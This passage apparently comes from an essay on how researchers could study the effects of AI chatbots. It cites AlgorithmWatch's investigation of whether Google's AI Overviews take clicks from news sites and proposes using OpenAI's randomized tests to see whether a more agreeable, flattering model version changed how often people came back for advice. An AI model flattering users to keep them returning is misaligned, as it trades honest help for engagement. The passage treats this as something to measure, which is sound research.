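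The law can already help with the fourth step. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using its approved access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take clicks from news sites. For the second and third steps, the most useful records would be the results of OpenAI's own tests. If those tests randomly assigned users to different versions and kept some of them on their assigned version for a year, researchers could see whether the more agreeable version changed how often people came back for advice. They could also ask the same people whom else they had consulted.
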